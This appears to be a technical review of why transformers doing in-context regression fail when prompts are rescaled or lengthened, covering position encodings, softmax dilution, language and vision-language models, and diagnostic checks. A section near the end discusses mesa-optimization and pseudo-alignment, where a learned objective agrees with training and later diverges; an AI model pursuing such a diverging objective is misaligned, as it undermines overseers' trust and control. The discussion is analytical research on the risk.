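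For in-context regression, a network with this property triples its prediction when every number in the prompt triples. That is correct for input scaling when the data lie on a line through the origin. Label scaling triples only the labels, so the property does not guarantee a correct prediction there. Several parts of a standard transformer also break the property, including the position vectors and the softmax.

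Inputs and labels need separate scales, much as distance and time have separate units in physics. *Neural Dimensional Analysis* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) turns this comparison into rules for transformers. Quantities must have the same unit before a network adds them, and the scores in a softmax must have no unit. The paper's transformer splits each vector h into a size s and a normalized vector h/s, and its attention and feed-forward steps work only on the normalized vector. If the answer needs a unit, the network multiplies by a separate scale at the end, as label normalization does.

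Kim and colleagues tested the design mainly on language models with 51 million to 1 billion weights. At 124 million weights, it ranked third of eight architectures in accuracy, very close to the best, and it trained stably over a sixteenfold range of learning rates. Handling scale inside the network therefore does little harm on text. But these models predicted words, which have no scale to restore, so the results don't show how well the design would do at regression.

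Kim and colleagues note that when a target depends on absolute size, or on the ratio between two scales, the network must retain that information. Regression depends on such ratios. If a network normalized every number in a prompt separately, labels of 2 and 4 would both become 1, and the network would lose the slope of the line. Dividing all the labels by one factor keeps their ratio, so a regression network needs one scale for all the labels in a prompt and another for all the inputs.

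## Whether longer prompts fail for the same reason as larger numbers

A prompt can also fall outside the training range by containing more examples than any training prompt. Staying accurate on such longer sequences is called length generalization. Least squares does this automatically, because extra noise-free examples don't change an estimate that is already exact. Transformers often don't, and they often fail on larger numbers too, so a single weakness might explain both failures.

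### More examples than in training

*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* tested networks with the GPT-2 design on 20-dimensional linear regression. The networks had trained on prompts of 40, 70 or 100 examples, and in every case the error spiked once the test prompts held more examples than the training prompts.

The paper suggests that the position vectors may cause the failure on longer prompts. Training adjusts the learned vector p for a position only if a training prompt reaches that position, so vectors for later positions keep their random starting values. Hill and colleagues' networks may have failed for a similar reason, because their embedding matrix also kept its starting values in directions that training never used.

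*In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) supports this explanation. Its networks trained on prompts of up to 40 examples of linear functions, which in one version had only 3 of their 20 weights nonzero. Removing the position vectors greatly improved accuracy on longer prompts and barely reduced it at the lengths used in training. The network still has information about the order of the entries, because each position attends only to itself and earlier ones.

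Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, separated the effect of unfamiliar positions from that of additional examples. They trained networks to predict both the next label and the uncertainty of that prediction. The training prompts had at most 44 examples, and the test prompts had up to 100. They measured error as the distance between the predicted uncertainty and the ideal Bayesian predictor's.

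The networks did much worse beyond 44 examples with ordinary position encodings, but stayed close to the ideal predictor without them. The researchers also trained two versions with a random offset added to the position numbers of each prompt, up to 22 in one and up to 100 in the other. This exposed the networks to high position numbers without long prompts. They did much better at the positions the offsets had covered, so unfamiliar position numbers caused most of the failure.

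Networks trained only on prompts with at least 45 examples had more trouble with short prompts. Even without position encodings, their error rose on prompts with fewer than about 20 examples.

Liu and colleagues used a different remedy for larger inputs. They trained networks on 8-dimensional inputs and, for every prompt, drew a new random variance between 0 and 2 for each coordinate. This made the networks more robust to several new input distributions, including one with a variance of 4 in every coordinate, which is equivalent to doubling the usual inputs.

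Removing position encodings has little downside in regression because the order of the examples doesn't matter. There is no equivalent remedy for scale, since the network has to use the numbers themselves.

### What averaging over more examples does

Even without position encodings, a network may have learned constants that suit one prompt length. The effect is easy to calculate for a single linear-attention layer. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* derives the error of a layer that trained on N examples and receives M at test time. For noise-free labels and d independent inputs with variance 1, its formula gives

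NMSE = [(d + 1)/M + (d + 1)²/N²] / [1 + (d + 1)/N]²

For 20 coordinates, the values are:

| Examples in the test prompt | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 400 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer trained on 40 examples | 1.02 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Layer trained on the test length | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0 |

Longer prompts always reduce the error of the layer trained on 40 examples, but never below 0.12. Its stored step size of 40/61 suits prompts of 40 examples, and with unlimited examples it makes the predictions a third too small. Short prompts are worse, because the stored step is then too large. With 10 examples, the layer does slightly worse than always answering zero. The networks of Liu and colleagues also had more trouble with shorter prompts than with longer ones.

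More examples don't make up for a change of scale. If the inputs triple in size, the same layer has an NMSE of 42 with 40 examples and 24 with unlimited examples. More examples also don't make up for a change of scale in the deeper linear-attention models that Bordelon and colleagues trained on a single covariance.

One type of model fails on longer prompts for the same reason it fails on larger inputs. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the weights store the factor η/n. If the prompt has 10n examples, the sum that this factor multiplies is about ten times as large, which has the same effect as a step size ten times too large. The layer in the table avoids this by dividing by the actual number of examples. Softmax attention avoids it too, because its attention weights always sum to 1.

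### Length generalization in other tasks

Researchers studied length in other tasks before regression. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that language models often fail on problems longer than those from training. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) trained transformers to imitate automata, simple machines that update a state after each symbol, and identified unseen positions as a major cause of failure on longer sequences. Networks with the usual wave-shaped position encoding did as well as those with other encodings at the training length of 40, but sometimes lost more accuracy at 80.

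*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) found that transformers without position encodings generalized better to longer sequences than those with any of the explicit encodings it tested. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) conjectured in *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?* that transformers tend to generalize to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. RASP-L is a small language that describes what transformers can compute.

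### How softmax spreads its weight

Position encodings are not the only difficulty. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that softmax attention must spread out as a sequence grows if its scores stay within fixed limits. Let δ be the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores. Each of the n weights then satisfies

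e^(−δ)/n ≤ aⱼ ≤ e^δ/n

The numerator of a softmax weight is at most the exponential of the highest score, and the denominator, a sum of n terms, is at least n times the exponential of the lowest. Dividing the first bound by the second gives the upper limit on the weight, and the lower limit follows in the same way. Since δ doesn't depend on n, every weight must shrink towards zero as positions are added.

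The earlier calculation of attention weights used a gap of 5 between the top score and all the others. With the same gap and more positions, the weights become:

| Positions | Largest weight | All other weights together | Effective context size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 1.6 |
| 400 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 13 |
| 4,000 | 0.036 | 0.964 | 661 |

With 40 positions, the attention head's output comes mostly from one entry, but with 4,000 positions and the same scores, it is close to the average of all the entries.

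Veličković and colleagues prove that attention scores in language models have fixed limits, because there are finitely many possible tokens and every layer is continuous. Regression prompts can contain any number, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly. But the GPT-2 design normalizes inputs before attention, which also limits the scores, so dilution must eventually occur as regression prompts get longer.

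How soon it occurs depends on δ, the difference between a head's highest and lowest attention scores. Veličković and colleagues measured δ in Google's Gemma language models on a file of about 4,000 tokens. The average over all heads was 5.7 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.8 in the 7-billion-parameter one. A head with a δ of 5.7 can give at most about 7 percent of its attention to one of 4,000 positions. Some heads had a much larger δ, up to 14.8 in the smaller model, which is enough to give half the head's attention to a single position among 2.6 million.

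Dilution matters most for functions that Veličković and colleagues call sharp, whose output depends on a fixed number of the inputs. The maximum of a list is sharp, but the average is not. They trained a network with one attention head to find the largest item in a set of up to 16 and report one of its features. Averaged over ten training runs, its accuracy was:

| Items | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
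|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 98.6% | 94.3% | 81.3% | 53.8% | 22.6% | 12.4% |
| Adaptive temperature | 98.6% | 94.5% | 82.1% | 57.7% | 24.9% | 14.0% |

Dilution may explain only part of the decline. The items always came from the same distribution, so the two largest values tend to be closer together in larger sets. The head then has to distinguish smaller differences to give the right item the highest score.

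Regression is closer to averaging than to finding a maximum. The last-layer attention that Naim, Fouilhé and Asher examined was already fairly even, so spreading it over more examples should do little harm.

However, a regression network may also contain sharp steps, such as copying each input next to its label. Dilution could eventually blur this copying, but tests with up to 100 examples were probably too short to show it. With a gap of 5, increasing the number of positions from 40 to 100 lowers the largest attention weight only from 0.79 to 0.60.

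### Sharper scores and normalized outputs

One remedy is to enlarge the scores as the sequence grows. Veličković and colleagues mention earlier methods that multiply them by log n, including one from Chiang and Cholak's *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022). If the factor is set to 1 at the training length of 40, it becomes ln n / ln 40 for other lengths, and the same head behaves as follows:

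| Positions | Factor | Gap after scaling | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 5 | 0.79 |
| 400 | 1.62 | 8.1 | 0.89 |
| 4,000 | 2.25 | 11.2 | 0.95 |

The scaling more than makes up for the dilution in this case. Compared with the top position, the others together have a weight of

(n − 1)e^(−Δ)

where Δ is the gap. After scaling, this is approximately n^(1 − Δ/ln 40), with Δ measured at 40 positions. It shrinks as n grows if the original gap was above ln 40, or about 3.7. Heads with smaller gaps still lose focus, but more slowly than before.

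The log n rule treats every head the same way, while the adaptive temperature of Veličković and colleagues depends on how widely a head has spread its weights. They collected cases in which the largest item didn't receive the highest score, found the temperature that would have given that item the most weight, and fitted a curve to the results. Their rule lowers the temperature of a head with widely spread attention and never raises it above 1.

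Sharpening the trained network's attention raised accuracy by 3.9 percentage points at 1,024 items and by 1.6 points at 16,384. These gains are statistically significant but small, and sharpening doesn't help if the wrong item has the highest score. Veličković and colleagues describe the method as ad hoc.

On harder tasks, adaptive temperature worked only when the model trained with it. Researchers fine-tuned the 2-billion-weight Gemma model on 30 algorithms, such as sorting and finding paths in graphs, with and without adaptive temperature. The version that used it was more accurate on nearly all of them. A few of the exceptions, including bubble sort, filled much of the model's context window, exceeding the lengths used to fit the temperature curve.

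*On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (2025) looks at what happens after attention. If the value vectors are independent, with a variance of s² in each entry, and the weights don't depend on them, then the variance of the attention output is

s² Σⱼ aⱼ² = s² / (effective context size)

In the example without scaling, the output typically varies by 0.79s at 40 positions but by 0.04s at 4,000. Later layers then receive vectors that vary far less than those they trained on.

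The paper's remedy is to normalize the attention output immediately. Standard transformers use LayerNorm, but not at this point. The added normalization significantly improved length generalization in models with one layer and one attention head. According to the paper, it corrects only part of the change and may not work as well in larger models.

The shrinking variation can help in regression, because all the labels in a prompt come from the same function. As the prompt grows, their average keeps its information about w and loses mainly sampling error.

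### Opposite effects on attention

Longer prompts and larger inputs tend to shift attention in opposite directions. In the ratio (n − 1)e^(−Δ), adding positions increases n − 1, which moves weight away from the top position. Larger inputs or queries tend to widen the gap Δ, as described under the third view, which moves weight back towards the top position. Making a prompt ten times as long has about the same effect on the ratio as lowering the gap by 2.3.

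A remedy for one problem could therefore worsen the other. Multiplying the scores by 1.62 on a prompt with 400 positions helps a head that has lost its focus, but it further concentrates a head that already attends to one oversized input. Demir and Doğan's correction for larger inputs could instead spread attention too widely. For tripled inputs, it divides the scores by about 9. If normalization has kept the gap at 5, the division reduces it to 0.56, and at 400 positions the largest weight falls from 0.27 to 0.004. A rule based on the weights themselves, such as adaptive temperature, is safer because it would not sharpen a head that is already concentrated, though it can't make one less concentrated either.

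Correcting for prompt length can harm regression when the inputs have the same scale as in training. He, Pan and colleagues trained a two-head softmax layer with a step size of 0.89, so its predictions should be about 11 percent too small on very long prompts. Scaling the attention scores scales the step size by the same factor. At 400 examples, the log n rule multiplies the scores by 1.62, which would raise the step size to 1.44 and make the predictions about 44 percent too large.

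Normalizing the attention output carries a similar risk, because it can remove information about the size of the labels.

Increasing the label scale also makes the correct answer larger, and a network with boundary values may be unable to output a number that large. Boundary values need not cause any error when the prompt gets longer, because the correct answer stays the same.

### Studies that vary both length and scale

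*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* tested regression networks on prompts longer than those used in training, with inputs of the usual variance and of 4 and 9 times that variance. Surprisingly, the spike in relative error beyond the training length became smaller as the variance grew. The paper doesn't explain why.

Larger inputs may make the untrained position vectors less important, because p stays the same size while the rest of the embedding grows. Alternatively, the networks may already have been inaccurate at the largest variance, which left less room for a spike. Repeating the test with the position vectors removed would show how length and scale interact without them.

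*SSA* varied both list length and number size in its second task, which was to classify whether every number in a list is positive. It trained networks on lists of 11 to 40 numbers with a standard deviation of 1, then tested them on lists of 10 to 200 numbers with standard deviations from 1 to 30. The softmax network stayed accurate on much longer lists of ordinary numbers but failed when a list contained very large ones. In one example, nearly all the attention went to the number 70, and the network wrongly classified the whole list as positive. It could still process large numbers, since it identified the sign of a single number correctly in every test.

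Two of Meta's Llama language models showed the reverse pattern. An 8-billion-weight model, fine-tuned on lists of up to 40 numbers, handled large numbers but not lists longer than 40. A 70-billion-weight model, given only five worked examples in its prompt, was fairly robust to large numbers but also failed on longer lists.

This is the clearest evidence that the two failures can occur separately, but the comparison has weaknesses. If the lists were plain random draws, only about one in a trillion lists of 40 numbers would be entirely positive. Answering "no" to every long list would then almost always be correct, so the small network's success on long lists may mean little. The Llama prompts required a separate answer at every point in the list, so a longer list also required a longer output. Language models also process numbers as text, so a large number doesn't necessarily produce a large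 embedding.

Replacing softmax with SSA made the small network more accurate on both longer lists and larger numbers, so a remedy for one problem doesn't always worsen the other. But this task may not need sharp attention. With the same scores, SSA can dilute attention faster than softmax as the list grows. If one position scores 5 and the other 39 score 0, SSA with b = 1 and n = 2 gives the top position a weight of 0.48, compared with 0.79 for softmax. At 400 positions, the weights are 0.08 and 0.27. Training could compensate with larger scores or a larger exponent. Testing SSA on finding the largest item would help show whether it does.

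Neither study reports how attention changes when prompt length and input scale vary together, so the idea that they have opposite effects on attention is an inference from the softmax formula and separate experiments. Normalization inside the network could weaken the effect of scale, and different heads could respond differently. Measuring each head's effective context size while varying both the number of examples and the magnitude of the inputs would test the idea directly.

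## What the failure means for trusting learned in-context algorithms

On familiar prompts, the degree-1 network of Naim and colleagues is off by about 0.5 percent of a typical target, so its answers closely match those of least squares. When the coefficients are up to ten times as large, it is off by nearly 80 percent. Testing only on familiar prompts would not have revealed this failure, yet researchers often treat accuracy on such prompts as a sign that a network has learned a regression algorithm.

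### What accuracy on familiar prompts can show

A network that is accurate on prompts from the training distribution must be using the examples, because every prompt has a new function. High accuracy also rules out cruder methods, such as averaging the nearest outputs. But if two programs agree on every prompt from that distribution, accuracy there can't show which one the network learned, however much they differ elsewhere.

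A simple bound shows how far a low error carries over to other prompts. Suppose no prompt is more than K times as likely under a new distribution as it was in training. Then

error on the new distribution ≤ K × error on the training distribution

because the new average gives no prompt more than K times its old weight. For example, a quarter of the linear training functions have both coefficients between −0.5 and 0.5. Testing only on those functions gives K = 4, so the MSE can't exceed 4 × 0.000009, or 0.000036. This is a useful guarantee for smaller coefficients. For coefficients up to 2, three quarters of the functions never occur in training, so no finite K exists and the bound says nothing.

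In 20 dimensions, the bound is useless even for smaller weights. Halving 20 normally distributed weights gives K = 2²⁰, or about a million. The bound on the error of Garg and colleagues' network is then about 600, while always answering zero would give an error of 0.25. The network's measured error was 0.0008, but only a test at that scale could show this.

Even perfect agreement on all possible prompts would not identify the algorithm because, as Hill and colleagues point out, different procedures can lead to the same predictor. For example, gradient descent, run long enough under suitable conditions, gives the same answer as the least-squares formula. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only needs predictions, but it matters for claims about what a network computes internally.

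### Looking inside the network

A defender of the algorithmic view can reply that researchers can examine the weights instead of relying on accuracy. This works for a single layer of linear attention. Von Oswald and colleagues matched the layer's trained weights to a gradient step, and both the layer and the gradient step lost accuracy together as the inputs grew. Once we know the step size, we can calculate the input scales at which the layer will lose accuracy before running a test.

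Larger or less simplified networks are harder to interpret. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* trained small networks to output the least-squares estimate itself, a more direct target than the usual one. The paper aimed to show that trained networks use the mechanism it had constructed. But many sets of weights represent the same attention layer, so a network whose weights differ from the constructed ones may still use the same method.

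Identifying the algorithm isn't enough to trust it, because its constants also matter. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* builds a network that computes the least-squares formula, but its last weight is −RN, where N is the number of examples and R is another constant, so the network is built for one prompt length.

The construction also needs a large number of examples, N, because attention includes the query when it averages the inputs. With 50 examples, a query of 1 moves that average by about 0.02, but a query of 100 moves it by about 2. So even a network correctly described as computing least squares might fail when the query is scaled.

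### Mesa-optimization

The claim that transformers run gradient descent also bears on AI safety. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally for outputs, plans or strategies that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Training is an optimizer because it searches for weights with a low loss, and the objective it uses is called the base objective. If training produces a network that is also an optimizer, that network is called a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective.

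Whether something is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which runs no search itself but keeps water in a bottle because its designer did the searching.

Hubinger and colleagues worry that the two objectives may agree during training and diverge later, which they call pseudo-alignment. Suppose an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to reach red objects instead, and in a maze with blue doors it would then navigate skilfully to the wrong place.

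For in-context regression, the base objective is the squared error of the predictions, averaged over training prompts. A network that ran gradient descent would have the squared error on the prompt's examples as its mesa-objective, and would search for the weight vector w that minimizes it. Whether a dozen fixed steps count as a search is debatable. A linear-attention layer that takes a gradient step also computes only the direction that reduces the total error, never the error itself, so the objective is arguably not explicit.

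A network could be accurate at every scale by computing the least-squares formula, which involves no search. Whether a network stays accurate when its inputs are rescaled is therefore not evidence for or against mesa-optimization.

Scale failures can help identify which parts of a learned optimizer depend on its training conditions. With a fixed step size, tripling the inputs makes the search overshoot the best w, although the best w does not change. A fixed ridge penalty changes the objective, so when the inputs shrink, the minimum moves further from the true slope and even a perfect search ends at the wrong slope. Only the ridge penalty resembles pseudo-alignment, because its error is in the objective rather than the search.

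Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer to pursue its mesa-objective fairly robustly when the distribution changes, because it computes its behaviour from that objective. The results for linear attention show that this isn't always true, since a single unsuitable constant can stop a model from achieving the right objective. However, a more capable optimizer might adjust its own step size, so these results are weak evidence about the advanced systems that concern Hubinger and colleagues.

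The polynomial networks may not be optimizers. Their predictions grow more slowly than the labels, which no choice of step size can explain, and the set regressor failed in a similar way. Hubinger and colleagues use the neutral term "learned algorithm" for whatever training produces, which fits the evidence on these networks better than "optimizer" does.

### Language models and numbers written as text

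The networks in the regression experiments have about ten million weights and receive numbers as quantities, so a larger number produces a larger embedding. The results apply most directly to similar networks. Naim and colleagues mention small transformers used for tabular prediction, reinforcement learning and scientific estimation.

Large language models read numbers as pieces of text. Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025), in *Robustness is Important*, note that OpenAI's GPT-4o splits 0.1875 into four tokens: "0", ".", "187" and "5". Multiplying a number by ten may move the decimal point and change little else.

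Naim and colleagues argue that making a network larger does not remove the bound that final normalization imposes. This is true when the network outputs its prediction directly as a number. In a language model, normalization limits the scores of possible next tokens, but the model can still write a number of any size as a series of tokens. The second view applies more easily to language models, because some magnitudes are much more common than others in training text.

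Language models can do some regression from examples. *From Words to Numbers* (2024) found that GPT-4 and Claude 3 rivalled linear regression and gradient boosting, a method based on decision trees. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues gave Qwen-3 models with 8 to 32 billion weights up to 49 noisy examples of random functions (*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, 2026). The models' errors approached those of Gaussian-process regression, a strong classical method for such functions.

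The test by Akata and colleagues was less demanding than it seems, because the noise had the same variance as the functions. Even perfect knowledge of a function would have reduced the average error by only 29 percent compared with always answering zero. The inputs also all came from the same range, 0 to 29, so the results don't show what happens when their scale changes.

Liu, Yang and Adomavicius tested a linear function of ten variables and got worse results. The table shows the average absolute error for normally distributed inputs.

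| Method | Average absolute error |
|---|---|
| Always predicting the mean | 1.53 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 10 examples in the prompt | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 500 examples in the prompt | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on 4,000 examples | 0.12 |
| Linear regression on 4,000 examples | 0.08 |

GPT-4o-mini was not running least squares even at an ordinary scale. Its error was 0.93, while least squares with 20 examples would have an expected error of about 0.1. So the gap between the model and linear regression isn't explained by linear regression having many more examples than the prompts did.

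Irrelevant changes to the prompt also affected the answers. Renaming variables, for example from "X0" to "First_Variable", changed the error by 82 percent in one setting, and reversing the order of the examples changed it by 34 percent in another. Liu, Yang and Adomavicius also varied the scale of the variables and reported reasonable accuracy, especially after fine-tuning. GPT-4o-mini is an older and fairly small model, so its errors are weak evidence about the best current models.

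### Unusual scales in language models

Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, tested a language model on queries far outside the range of its examples. They gave it two points with inputs between −5 and 5, told it whether the function was linear or bell-shaped, and asked for values at 40 inputs between 10 and 10,000. The model's predictions broadly continued the straight lines and stayed near zero for the bell curves, whereas the small transformers' predictions settle at boundary values. But the test covered only three functions of each kind, the prompt named the right kind, and Lei and Cooper judged the fit from plots without giving error figures.

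In a separate test with bell curves, Lei and Cooper found that GPT-4o's predictions rarely exceeded about 1. Perhaps the model learned to predict a height of 1 because many textbook bell curves have that height. A learned pattern can therefore limit predictions even when the architecture allows larger numbers.

In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the scale of real data. They tested five language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 20 datasets from nine scientific fields. With five examples, the median R² was 0.346 for the language models and −0.081 for the best conventional methods. With 100 examples, the two groups were nearly equal, at 0.865 and 0.846.

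Much of the early advantage came from variable names, which help a model draw on its knowledge of the subject. The next table shows how much adding names to the prompt increased the median R² with five examples.

| Names and values | Increase in R² |
|---|---|
| Correct names, original values | 0.343 |
| Correct names, rescaled values | 0.234 |
| Names attached to the wrong variables | 0.046 |
| Names from an unrelated field | −0.063 |

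Rescaling removed about a third of the benefit of correct names, so the models were using knowledge of how large the quantities usually are. This isn't necessarily a fault, because five examples usually can't determine a function of 4 to 30 variables, and a good Bayesian predictor would use such knowledge too. With 100 examples, correct names added only 0.04, which suggests that familiar magnitudes matter much less once there is enough data. However, the experiment by Ma and colleagues measures how much names help, not how well the models fit rescaled numbers without them.

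Evidence from arithmetic is mixed. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) put larger numbers into word problems without changing the reasoning they required. With numbers between 1 million and 10 million, the rate of logical errors rose by 14 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B, the worst affected model. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) found that large numbers sometimes made multiplication and division harder, but that they didn't fully explain why accuracy fell as calculations became longer.

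Transformers may represent a number's size but have difficulty using it. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), simple classifiers used language models' hidden vectors to decide which of two numbers was larger. The classifiers were much more accurate than the models' own answers, and their accuracy didn't fall for longer or larger numbers.

A language model that can run code can instead pass the examples to a least-squares program. Their scale then hardly affects the calculation, but the model still has to choose a suitable method and copy the data correctly. Liu, Yang and Adomavicius excluded this use of code, so their results don't apply to it.

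Researchers could compare language models directly with the small transformers by multiplying the labels in the same prompts by 3, 10 and 1,000 and plotting the NMSE, without letting the models use code. If errors rose at 3 but not at 10, the cause would more likely be the changed digits than the size of the numbers.

### How closely vision-language models follow a supplied scale

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given* (September 2026) measures a similar failure in models that answer questions about videos. A video alone doesn't show how large its objects are, so each question supplies a reference, such as the diameter of a ball. If the reference and any camera distances in the question are multiplied by α, the correct answer is also multiplied by α.

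The paper uses the response slope, which is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the answer against the logarithm of α. The slope is 1 if the model follows the reference fully and 0 if it ignores it. At a slope of 0.7, a tenfold larger reference makes the answer only about five times as large, which corresponds to a response ratio, as used for label scaling, of about 0.5 at α = 10.

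The researchers tested eight models on 159 questions, with α from 0.01 to 100. They scored each answer by the share of ten error limits, from loose to strict, that it met. Accuracy is the average of these scores.

| Model | Accuracy at α = 0.01 | Accuracy at α = 1 | Accuracy at α = 100 | Median slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | 21.7% | 45.4% | 17.8% | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 23.5% | 43.5% | 22.1% | 0.71 |
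| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.1% | 40.1% | 18.4% | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.6% | 27.3% | 24.7% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 28.9% | 52.6% | 29.8% | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.5% | 50.2% | 28.3% | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.8% | 42.0% | 22.8% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.0% | 29.5% | 26.2% | 0.94 |

Every model was most accurate at the true scale, although the models were told to trust the reference even if it seemed unusual. The slope was lowest for internet footage, with a median of 0.42 across models, and reached 0.93 for clips without a background. This suggests that models rely on the usual sizes of objects they recognize, as expected under the second view.

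When asked by what factor a change would alter the outcome, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B usually answered correctly, so a lack of physical knowledge doesn't explain the failure. But their answers in metres often changed when nothing relevant had changed. Even writing 1 cm as 10 mm altered most answers, so how a number is written matters as well as its size.

The paper then describes a model with 3 billion weights trained on simulated videos. By default, the method multiplies the model's own answer at the true scale by α to produce training answers at other scales. The table compares this with training on exact answers, with both tested on simulated videos of a kind not seen in training.

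| Training | Accuracy at α = 1 | Average accuracy from α = 0.05 to 20 | Median slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 20.8% | 0.66 |
| Own answers at several scales | 36.0% | 30.0% | 0.94 |
| Exact answers at the true scale only | 37.1% | 18.8% | 0.18 |
| Exact answers at several scales | 35.2% | 34.8% | 0.92 |

The model trained on exact answers at the true scale was the most accurate at that scale, but it almost stopped using the reference. It also failed worst at other scales, yet it would have looked best in a test at the true scale alone. This is direct evidence that accuracy at the training scale can improve while the learned procedure becomes less general.

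Training at several scales also helped at scales beyond the training range. On the original benchmark of 159 questions, which has more varied videos, training on the model's own answers raised the slope from 0.33 to 0.57 and average accuracy from 17.1 to 23.4 percent, so much of the failure remained.

### Checks before relying on a prediction

Rescaling a prompt is the simplest check, because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. If all the example labels are multiplied by some factor, the prediction should be multiplied by the same factor.

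Input scaling as defined earlier requires new labels from the underlying function, which is unknown for most real data. A test on real data can instead multiply the inputs and the query by c and leave the labels unchanged, as when converting metres to centimetres. The least-squares weights then shrink by a factor of c, so the least-squares prediction stays the same. In the earlier example with f(x) = 2x, tripling the inputs and the query changes the prediction of one gradient step with η = 0.5 from 1 to 9, which shows that the step size doesn't adjust to the input scale.

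This check misses errors that stay proportional at every scale. A model that always outputs half the correct value passes, and so does any model that standardizes the data before processing it, however poor its predictions. A failed check can also be a false alarm if absolute size is informative, as in the experiments with named variables.

Detecting the problem doesn't solve it, either. When the vision-language researchers used measured slopes to correct an untrained model's answers, accuracy fell by 4.7 percentage points. The correction was least reliable for questions with a small slope, where it was most needed.

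A second check is to hide the labels of a few examples and see whether the model or a classical estimator predicts them more accurately. This would have exposed GPT-4o-mini's errors on linear data. It works less well with very few examples, when a language model's background knowledge may make it more accurate than the classical method. Success on hidden labels also does not show that either method can handle a query far outside the range of the examples.

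For a small transformer, a program can also flag prompts outside the training range by comparing their inputs, labels and length with the training data. But a prompt can be unfamiliar as a whole even when each number is within range, as with the steep functions given to the network trained on values up to 5.

Hill and colleagues' hidden-state signature can detect some of these cases, but it missed 19 percent of unfamiliar prompts and wrongly flagged about 6 percent of familiar ones. If one prompt in a hundred were unfamiliar, only about one warning in eight would be correct.

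For language models, the training range is usually unknown. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* found that most numbers in widely used benchmark datasets were small. This gives a rough idea of which magnitudes are unusual, but it can't show where a particular model will start to fail.
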